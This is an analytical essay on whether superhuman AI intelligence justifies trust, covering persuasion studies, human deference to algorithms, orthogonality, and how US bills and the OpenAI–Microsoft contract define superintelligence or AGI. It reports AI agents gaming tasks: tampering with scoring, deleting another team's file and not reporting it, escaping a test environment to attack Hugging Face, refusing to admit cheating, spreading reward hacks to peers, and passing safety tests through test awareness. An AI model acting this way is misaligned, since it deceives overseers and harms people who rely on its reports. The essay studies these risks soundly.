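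Testing AI on professional work usually requires human graders. Margondai and colleagues describe GDPval, an OpenAI test with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a report. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. This is a sensible way to test whether AI has caught up with experts, but it works less well once AI is ahead. The graders had only limited agreement even on work of about their own standard. Burnell and colleagues note a similar problem with creativity, where quality is hardest to judge when the work has entirely new features.

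Graders who know less than the system can mark its correct answers wrong. Suppose a panel grades answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about economic policy, and the panel is wrong about 20 of them. A system that gets every question right scores 80, while one that has learned to predict the panel's opinions scores 100. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't correct the ranking.

People can often judge work that they couldn't do themselves. Ruth, the ordinary mathematician, can follow proofs that she could never have found, and economists might change their minds once the system explains where they went wrong. But the graders must be able to tell a good explanation from one that merely sounds good, and they may not manage that when the subject is beyond them.

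Someone could instead test the system only on tasks where the results are easy to check, and infer that it is also ahead of humans on other tasks. That inference is weak in the "contingent" world that Epoch AI describes, where abilities are separate, because the tasks that are easy to check are also the easiest to train a system on. Ethics is even harder to test, since people disagree about what a better answer would be.

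### A claim with named opponents

A good test of superhuman ability is possible when the claim is narrow. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether AI is better than people at changing minds in a written conversation (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and published their plans in advance. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and a control group chatted with AI about something unrelated to politics.

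The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, 56 debaters of world championship standard and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The experts had time to prepare and could win cash bonuses. AI beat every group, leading the canvassers by 5.9 points and the debaters by 6.0 in the experiment that included them.

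Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them study the AI that had beaten them. This reduced AI's lead to 4.1 points. AI moved people by about 14 points on average compared with the control group, while the best individual persuader moved them by an estimated 9.9. The gap is wide, but the sample of fewer than 300 persuaders almost certainly did not include the most persuasive person alive.

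AI's lead came from writing more and replying faster. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. Whether AI counts as the better persuader therefore depends on whether the test limits its speed and length. A political campaign has no reason to impose those limits, so the unlimited comparison is more relevant for predicting how AI will affect elections.

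In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This is better evidence than a change in ratings because people gave up real money, though only a small amount.

When the researchers followed up five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They found no lasting effect of either on donations.

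Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to other settings, because everyone typed to strangers and the participants were volunteers from an online survey site. A friend, a politician speaking face to face, or an experienced negotiator might do better than a stranger. The choice of measure also matters, because winning a debate in front of judges is a different skill from changing the mind of the person you are talking to. In *This House Debates AI*, an older model took part in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters, and independent raters judged who had won. The model won 51.2% of its debates and came sixth out of 21. It was a weaker model, so the two studies don't conflict.

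Persuasion is easy to measure because a test only has to record whether people changed their minds, not whether they were right to. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' factual claims and found that accurate and inaccurate ones were associated with about equally large changes of opinion. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated with whether listeners felt that their conversation partner had made things up (0.05). If a government asked the same listeners to grade AI systems on the quality of their policy advice, a system could score well by making a great many claims, true or false.

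## Whether greater intelligence would be a reason for trust

Suppose that an AI system has passed a good test, and nobody seriously disputes that it is more intelligent than all humans. A hospital now has to decide whether to let it choose treatments without a doctor's approval. The case for doing so goes roughly like this:

1. The system is more intelligent than all humans.
2. Its judgement about treatments is therefore more reliable than any doctor's.
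3. It will use that judgement for the ends that the hospital and its patients have.
4. The hospital can know all this.

If all four claims are true, the hospital should let the system decide, or at least tell its doctors to defer to it.

People assume this argument more often than they defend it. Bostrom's 2014 book comes closest to defending the first half. It proposes a principle of epistemic deference, under which we should defer to a superintelligence's opinions where we can, because its beliefs would probably be truer than ours on most topics. But Bostrom doesn't assume that a superintelligence would share our goals, and much of the book is about how to make sure that it does. Even Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule because they knew best, thought that knowledge was not enough. In the *Republic* he also forbids the rulers to own property, so that they have no private interests that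 conflict with the city's.

### The case for deferring

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that people should treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out themselves. They should then let the authority's belief replace their own reasons, not just weigh it alongside them.

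There is a good argument for deferring to a more accurate system, even if doing so sounds servile. Suppose each scan either shows a tumour or doesn't, a system reads 90 scans in 100 correctly, a doctor reads 70 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 scans, with the system right on 27 and the doctor right on 7. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. If she overrules it only when she feels sure, she improves accuracy only if she is right more than half of those times, and she is right in only about one in five of all their disagreements.

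Experiments and field studies mostly agree with the arithmetic. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 comparisons of experts' judgement with formulas or statistical tables. The formulas and tables were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of cases.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64, but they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The average hides a split:

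| Who was better alone | The pair compared with the better one alone |
|---|---|
| AI | Worse by 0.54 |
| People | Better by 0.46 |

A loss of 0.54 would move an average performer down to about the 29th percentile. Where people were better judges than the AI, they also seem to have been good at telling when the AI was right.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations about releasing defendants before trial, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Both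 systems are now old, and overruling better ones would probably do more harm.

This is good evidence for deferring to a better predictor, but it has little to do with intelligence. Many of the formulas that beat the experts mostly just added up a few facts about each case, and nobody would call them intelligent. They deserved deference because of their record on similar cases. If the AI system has a good record with patients like the hospital's own, the hospital has a reason to defer to it whether or not it is more intelligent than all humans. Without such a record, the system's intelligence is some reason to expect good results, but a trial would be better evidence.

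Zagzebski gives a second reason for trusting other people. They have much the same faculties as we do and the same natural desire for truth, so anyone who trusts her own mind has no good reason to distrust theirs from the outset. It is not clear that this reason extends to an AI system, so trust in one would have to depend more on its record.

### Reliable on average, or about this patient

Greater intelligence also doesn't guarantee better judgement "on the matter at hand", because a system with a jagged profile can have better judgement on average but worse judgement about a particular case. Suppose the system that gets 90 scans in 100 right is correct about 97% of ordinary scans, but only 40% of scans showing a rare condition, which make up 12 in every 100. The doctor is right about 70% of both. If she deferred on the ordinary scans and overruled the system on the rare ones, about 94 scans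 in 100 would be read correctly. This only works if she can recognise the rare ones. The remaining 10% of judges in the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, so some people can evidently recognise when to overrule a system.

Gans works out what this kind of knowledge is worth. In his model, using the AI on task $x$ gives a benefit of

$$U(x) = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2(x)}{q},$$

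and not using it gives 0. Here $\sigma^2(x)$ is the expected squared error on that task, and $q$ is smaller when mistakes matter more. On his bridge of knowledge, the average squared error on a span is one sixth of its length. Take the bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, and let $q$ be 1. An evaluator who used the average span of 5 metres would expect a gain of 1 − 5/6, or 0.17 per task. But 80% of tasks fall on the long spans, where the AI does more harm than good, so a user who always defers loses 0.13 per task. A user who can tell which span she is on defers only on the short ones and gains 0.13.

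The same AI is therefore worth using for one person and not for the other. Gans shows that when there are many kinds of task, even users who learn as efficiently as possible may be slow to learn where a model is reliable. A developer can help by making the system output a confidence estimate, provided the estimate is accurate.

If the doctor follows Zagzebski's advice to let an authority's belief replace her own reasons, she puts aside everything she knows about doses and has no way to notice when the system prescribes ten times too much. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey similarly argues in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) that a follower who has handed over all her judgement to a religious leader has no way to recognise that he is abusing her. A defender of deference can reply that the doctor should keep enough of her own reasons to judge whether the system is still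 an authority. That is sensible, but it means that she never defers completely.

None of this is a problem if the system is better than every doctor on every kind of scan, including the rare ones. Deferring to it would then be more accurate for every kind of scan, and the hospital could consider what the system will do with its better judgement.

### Whether a more intelligent system would share our ends

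An AI system might know better than anyone how long a patient would live with and without chemotherapy. But whether an extra six months are worth the side effects depends on what she wants. The philosopher David Estlund replies to people who think experts should rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A very intelligent system could answer that it will find out what the patient wants and act on that. To trust this answer, the hospital needs to know what the system is trying to do.

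Bostrom doubts that intelligence alone shows whether a system can be trusted. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. As a small example, a programmer can make a strong chess program try to lose by reversing the score it gives to each position, and the program will then search just as deeply for ways to give its pieces away.

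Critics fairly point out that the thesis establishes what is possible, not what is likely. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, rather than picking goals at random, so the systems may well end up with goals close to ours. But this is a reason to trust the training rather than the system's intelligence.

A more ambitious reply to Bostrom is that intelligence itself leads to good ends. David Chalmers discusses this view in *The Singularity* (2010) and traces it to Kant. If more intelligent agents are more rational, and fully rational agents are moral, we could expect a superintelligence to be extremely moral. On the opposing view, which goes back to Hume, an agent can use reason to work out how to get what it wants, but not to decide what to want.

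The Kantian view has some support, because arguments have changed people's ends. The campaign against slavery owed something to arguments that slaveholders couldn't answer. But most people who changed their minds already cared about somebody, and the arguments convinced them that others mattered for the same reasons. A system that began without concern for anyone might follow every step of the argument and not change its ends, much as a con artist can understand why his victims would object and still cheat them.

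The Kantian view would also give the hospital less assurance than it needs, because a perfectly moral system might not serve the hospital's ends. It might conclude that the money for hip replacements would save far more lives if spent on malaria nets, and move it. That might be right, but a hospital that expected the system to treat its patients would have been badly mistaken about what it was deploying.

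Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to combining Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with fears of superintelligence. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds means to given ends, from general intelligence, which can also reflect on the ends. They argue that the claim that AI will become superintelligent and escape our control relies on the general sense, while the orthogonality thesis relies on the instrumental sense, since an agent that could reflect on its goals might give up a stupid one. They conclude that the standard argument for existential risk is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses.

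They are right that the two senses are different, but the argument for risk can probably get by with just one. A system that was far better than people at research, planning and persuasion would be dangerous if it had the wrong goal, even if it never asked whether the goal was worth pursuing. It could also reflect and keep its goal. To reject making paperclips as pointless, it would have to judge them by some standard that it cared about more, and if paperclips were what it cared about most, it would have no such standard. Müller and Cannon could reply that such a mind would not be fully general. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but it wouldn't make the system any less dangerous. (They accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage.)

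Their distinction does more harm to the argument for trust. The tests that could show a system to be ahead of all humans mostly measure instrumental intelligence, or how well it solves problems and achieves goals. The Kantian reason for expecting a system to have good ends applies only if the system reflects on its ends and is moved by what it finds. So someone who infers from test scores that a system will be moral is also using "intelligence" in two senses. In practice, Burnell and colleagues separate the two, leaving a system's tendencies, including its willingness to take risks and how far it shares human values, to different tests. A system could be in the 99th percentile for all ten of their faculties without anyone having measured those tendencies.

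### What current systems do

Current AI systems are not more intelligent than all humans in every respect, but they are capable enough to show whether capability and good behaviour go together. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

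Gray Swan averaged the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The table also includes four models' figures from 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
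| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Several of the strongest public models are near the top, which gives some support to the view that intelligence brings good behaviour. But the seven models that cheated least all came from two companies, so those companies' training methods may explain the pattern better than intelligence does. Claude Fable 5.2, arguably the strongest of the eight, cheated about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra.

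Even 0.8% is a lot for a system that works unsupervised. If that rate carried over to real work and the tasks were independent, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred tasks. The harm would also depend on what the agent could do. According to 东方财富网, a group of OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test in July broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A weaker system with the same inclination could not have done that.

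The independence assumption may be too optimistic when many agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw the team accept a cheat then cheated themselves. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. On new problems, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. A hospital that tested one copy of a system and then deployed a thousand could therefore get a very different rate from the one it measured.

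### How anyone would know

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed the evidence laypeople can use to decide which human experts to trust. They can listen to the experts' arguments, see whether other experts agree, look for formal recognition such as qualifications, look for conflicts of interest, and check past records. Most of this evidence is less useful for judging a system that is more intelligent than all humans. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims changed people's minds about as much as true ones, so convincing arguments are weak evidence. The only experts at the system's level would be other AI systems, which might have had similar training and share its faults. Nobody knows how to identify a system's interests reliably either, so the remaining evidence is its past record.

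Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a related worry of Henry Kissinger's, that relying on a supposedly superior system that can't explain its decisions is a fundamental problem for democracy. Müller adds that some philosophers think we hold machines to a double standard, since people often can't explain their decisions properly either. That is a good reply to anyone who would reject an AI system just for being opaque. But even when a surgeon can't explain her decisions, we have other reasons to think she wants her patients to live, including our long experience with human beings, and we don't have those reasons for an AI system.

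Asking the system doesn't solve the problem. Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Testing is difficult too. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model better behaved or only better at the tests.

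Bostrom gives a reason to expect this problem to get worse. Systems with very different final goals could share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. A system whose goal was to heal patients and one with an entirely different goal would both have reason to pass the hospital's safety test, so a pass would not help the hospital tell them apart. This requires a system that can tell when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

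### Safe because limited

The same report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing ends that people didn't intend. It first claims that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the abilities they would need to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It then argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe misalignment is unlikely.

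In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a longer investigation might have found stronger or weaker reasons for confidence.

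The limits on capability are already loosening. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from AI that automates AI research as low, but with less confidence than before because its models had reached the highest level its best tests could measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that this risk had been low for the July models, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

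A simple calculation shows why this matters for a permissive condition. The chance that a system deliberately causes a catastrophe is

$$p_{\text{catastrophe}} = p_{\text{try}} \times p_{\text{succeed}},$$

where $p_{\text{try}}$ is the chance that it makes a serious attempt and $p_{\text{succeed}}$ is the chance that such an attempt works. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the evidence about a system's ends is poor and leaves a 5% chance that it would try. If it is weak enough that an attempt would succeed one time in a thousand, the risk is 1 in 20,000. If it is more intelligent than all humans and would succeed half the time, the risk is 1 in 40. To get back to the old level of risk, the developer would need evidence that brought the chance of an attempt down from 5% to 0.01%.

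A rule that allows deployment once a system is more intelligent than all humans would therefore admit systems at about the point where we could no longer rely on their weakness to protect us, without requiring better evidence about their goals. Good behavior by earlier systems would be only weak evidence that later ones are safe, because the earlier systems had less to gain from misbehaving. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of problem by listing, as a limitation of its argument, that both capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

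There are two good replies in favor of more intelligent systems. One is that $p_{\text{try}}$ may fall as intelligence rises, because a more capable system understands better what people want from it. Gray Swan's results are consistent with that, but the fall from Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is a factor of about 80, and the made-up example requires a factor of 500. Cheating on a task is also very different from attempting a catastrophe, so a low rate of cheating is only weak evidence of a low rate of attempted catastrophes.

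The other reply is that people can often benefit from a system's intelligence without trusting it. We can rely on a computer-checked proof even if the system that produced it would have preferred to deceive us. Similarly, a hospital can let the system suggest diagnoses that a biopsy will confirm or refute, and extend its authority as the results come in. Refusing to do this would mean more wrong diagnoses, since the doctor in the earlier example misread 20 more scans in every hundred than the system did. But this approach works only where people can quickly find and correct mistakes. A system in charge of a power grid, or of training its own successor, might do damage that nobody could undo, even if it scored high for intelligence.

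## Laws, public statements and contracts that use the condition

Most of the politicians and campaigners who use the condition want to ban systems that meet it, not trust them. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the United States and the United Kingdom seek a ban. OpenAI and Microsoft put a similar condition, about AGI, into a contract. The drafters of the bills and the contract had to choose words that a court, a regulator or a business partner could apply to a real system.

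### What Sanders and Casar would ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want Congress to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. Their summary from early September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it in two ways. A system counts if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it is capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

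The summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" humans, which is a lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests. An AI system that wrote letters, kept accounts and planned journeys only as well as a competent clerk would match human performance at those tasks without exceeding it. *A Definition of AGI*, as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, uses the same verbs for an AI on a level with a well-educated adult. The summary would therefore ban AGI as well, unless "human" means the best humans.

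News reports mostly left out the word "match". Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, refers to AI that "exceeds human capabilities", and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) refers to AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains". A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, one of the sponsors, also left the word out. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes systems that "surpass human intelligence".

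Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that under the text the sponsors published later in September, a system counts if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. "Most" is narrower than "a broad range". The sponsors probably did make that change, because the September summary already shares several phrases with an earlier Senate bill that uses "match or exceed" together with "most domains or tasks". If they also borrowed this wording, "beats" is only Stan's shorthand for "match or exceed".

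Accounts also differ on when the sponsors introduced the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives 3 September. But the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called the legislation "forthcoming" that day, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out. The sponsors unveiled the text on 23 September, which Stan gives as the date of introduction. (Roll Call reported that afternoon that the bill still had no number.)

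The bill would also pause work on AI systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would take about 12 days to do that many. A developer can count operations in advance, so the pause would be much easier to apply than the ban. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

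Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but told reporters he wanted a more measured approach. The Associated Press considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

### A definition that bans nothing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced the earlier bill, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), to use its full title, treats an AI as superintelligence only if it has all of these characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

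- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adapting.
- It could potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control, at great risk to humanity.

The bill wouldn't ban a system that met this definition. The Department of Energy would test systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, advise Congress on whether any might become superintelligent, and suggest what to do about it, possibly including nationalisation. A developer that released such a system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. These duties depend on the number of operations, so a badly worded definition of superintelligence would, at worst, lead officials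 to spend some of their time studying the wrong systems.

The bill was still in committee in March 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from October 2025, has more than 71,000 signatures. Its introductory note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is a much stricter condition than either bill sets. For example, if a system did better than everyone at 60 out of 100 cognitive tasks, that would be most of the tasks, and surely a broad range, but nowhere near essentially all.

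The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in". Intelligence determines which systems the ban covers, but it isn't one of the conditions for lifting it. That is sensible, since greater intelligence alone is a poor reason to trust a system.

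The requirements for lifting the ban are as imprecise as the definition. Someone would have to decide which scientists to ask, whether 70% agreement counts as a consensus, and whether to measure public buy-in by poll or referendum. A petition can leave these decisions to legislators. A harder problem is that scientists would have to agree the system was safe before anyone built it, using evidence from weaker systems.

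A ban on development has a similar timing problem. Nobody can measure a system's intelligence before training it, so the developer may already have broken the law by the time test results are available. This is probably why Sanders and Casar want the new agency to "supervise the destruction" of any superintelligence, and it is a good reason to combine the ban with a limit on operations.

### Four systems under each definition

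The table applies the definitions to a pocket calculator, a strong chess program, Claude Fable 5.2 (the best public model in November 2026) and an imaginary system that beats leading experts at everything except physical work.

| | Calculator | Chess program | Claude Fable 5.2 | Beats experts at all but physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, comparison with humans | Escapes | Escapes | Undecided | Caught |
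| Sanders and Casar, disempowerment | Escapes | Escapes | Probably escapes | Undecided |
| S. 2938 | Escapes | Escapes | Undecided | Probably caught |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Undecided |

These definitions would not ban calculators or chess programs. Such systems do better than every human at arithmetic or chess, but the definitions require a broad range of tasks.

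Claude Fable 5.2 is much harder to classify. It matches a typical adult at a great many things, including translation, programming and mathematics, so the September summary covers it if the comparison is with typical adults. Compared with professionals, it did at least as well on fewer than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which might count as "a broad range" but not as "most". If a court relied on that index, the apparent change from "a broad range" to "most" could decide whether the model was legal.

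Claude Fable 5.2 probably couldn't disempower humanity. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's July models was low mainly because those models were limited, though Claude Fable 5.2 is newer. Under S. 2938, there is the same doubt about "most", and another about whether the model could change itself independently. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's AI research, but humans supervise that work. The Statement clearly doesn't cover the model, because the model does worse than professionals on more than half the projects.

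The imaginary system's weakness at physical work doesn't affect the comparisons with humans, which cover only cognitive tasks. It could matter for disempowerment, since a system without robots would have to get people to carry out its plans by persuading, paying or tricking them. The system probably meets S. 2938's definition, because anything better than experts at every cognitive task would be good at long projects and at AI research. Whether the Statement covers it depends on how far ahead of the experts it is, and on whether they included the best person in each field.

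Both bills also cover systems that someone could easily modify to meet the definition. This is wise in a ban, because a better harness can greatly improve a model after its release. But a court would have to decide what "easily" means, for example whether it includes a month's work by ten engineers.

### Leaving the decision to a panel

A contract can leave a term undefined and appoint someone to decide its meaning later. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes one attempt to do this. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft long provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's Charter, about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Willison thought such a contract needed a more concrete definition.

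| Date | How the companies would know that AGI had arrived |
|---|---|
| 2023 agreement, as reported in December 2024 | OpenAI has systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it |
| April 2026 | The revenue payments no longer depend on it |

An accountant could use the $100 billion figure, but would have to estimate what a system was *able* to earn. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence. OpenAI might reach the figure by selling advertising on a mediocre chatbot, and a system that outperformed every living scientist could miss it if it cost too much to run.

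Under the terms announced by Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end then, or in 2030 if that came first. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, whether or not the panel had verified AGI.

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, so it made sense for outside experts to check. Those experts would still have needed to decide what counted as AGI. Chen and colleagues concluded in early 2026 that language models already had general intelligence, and Marcus thought they were badly wrong. A panel of people who agreed with Chen might have approved a declaration that a panel of Marcus's allies would have rejected, even if every member was honest and looked at the same evidence.

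Under those terms, the panel would act only after OpenAI had made a declaration. This would be a serious flaw in a ban, because no developer would report its own system as illegal. A regulator using a panel would have to let the panel open inquiries itself and demand access to companies' unreleased systems.

OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement on 27 April 2026. OpenAI will now pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Verge both read this as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI (2026) said the new terms provide certainty and "long-term clarity".

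Microsoft and OpenAI had good lawyers and a great deal of money at stake, and they apparently preferred a date to a judgement about AGI. This is some evidence that the judgement was too uncertain to rely on, though they may have had other commercial reasons to renegotiate. A date works better for payments, because Microsoft can plan around 2030, than for safety, because legislators can't know in which year AI will become dangerous.

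### Open terms and prison sentences

Open terms are common in law. Drivers have to take reasonable care, for example, but no statute lists every careless thing a driver might do. Courts decide what counts as reasonable case by case, and insurers and driving instructors learn from the rulings. People can even be imprisoned for violating an open term. The Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies and cartels, makes it a crime to act "in restraint of trade". In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected the objection that this was too vague for a criminal law. Justice Holmes wrote that people's fates often depend on their judging some matter of degree correctly.

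Officials could also settle much of the meaning of "superintelligence" in advance. According to Roll Call, the Sanders and Casar bill would require companies to submit plans before developing advanced AI and to get final approval before releasing it to the public. A company unsure whether its next model would count as superintelligence could then ask the department before spending money on it. This is the best response to the complaint that nobody would know what the law forbids, provided the department gives clear answers and sticks to them.

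There is also a good argument for a ban that covers too much. Suppose that banning a harmless system costs society $B$, allowing a dangerous one costs $D$, and a borderline system has a probability $p$ of being dangerous. Banning it costs less on average when

$$pD > (1-p)B, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{B}{B+D}.$$

If the dangerous system would do a thousand times as much harm as the ban, the ban is worthwhile whenever $p$ is above about 0.1%. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would support a ban at an even lower probability. On these figures, legislators should be willing to ban hundreds of harmless systems to stop one that is dangerous.

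But $B$ could be large. If a court decided that today's best public models matched humans across a broad range of tasks, scientists and programmers would lose tools they use every day. The sponsors don't seem to want that. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and talked hopefully about medical breakthroughs. More importantly, the calculation supports setting a low bar, but it doesn't support leaving the bar unclear. Legislators could ban any system that matched the median professional on half of a published list of tasks. That ban would be at least as broad as the September summary on most readings, and developers would know whether it covered their systems.

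Developers need to know what a law using this condition forbids, because they could go to prison for breaking it. The US Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid, and courts strike down laws too vague to do so. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had been applying the clause to an imagined typical version of each crime instead of to what the defendant had done. The Court said it did not generally object to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to someone's real conduct.

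A ban on superintelligence would fall somewhere between those two. The court would have a real system to examine, but would have to compare it with an unspecified human on an unspecified range of tasks. This would hardly matter for a system far ahead of every expert in every field, but a defendant could fairly argue that nobody could have known whether the ban covered Claude Fable 5.2.

The penalties in the summary apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules. In criminal law, an attempt normally requires intent, so an engineer who honestly believed that a system did not meet the definition might have a defence. This would make the law fairer but harder to enforce, because the definition is so open that a developer could nearly always claim to have believed this.

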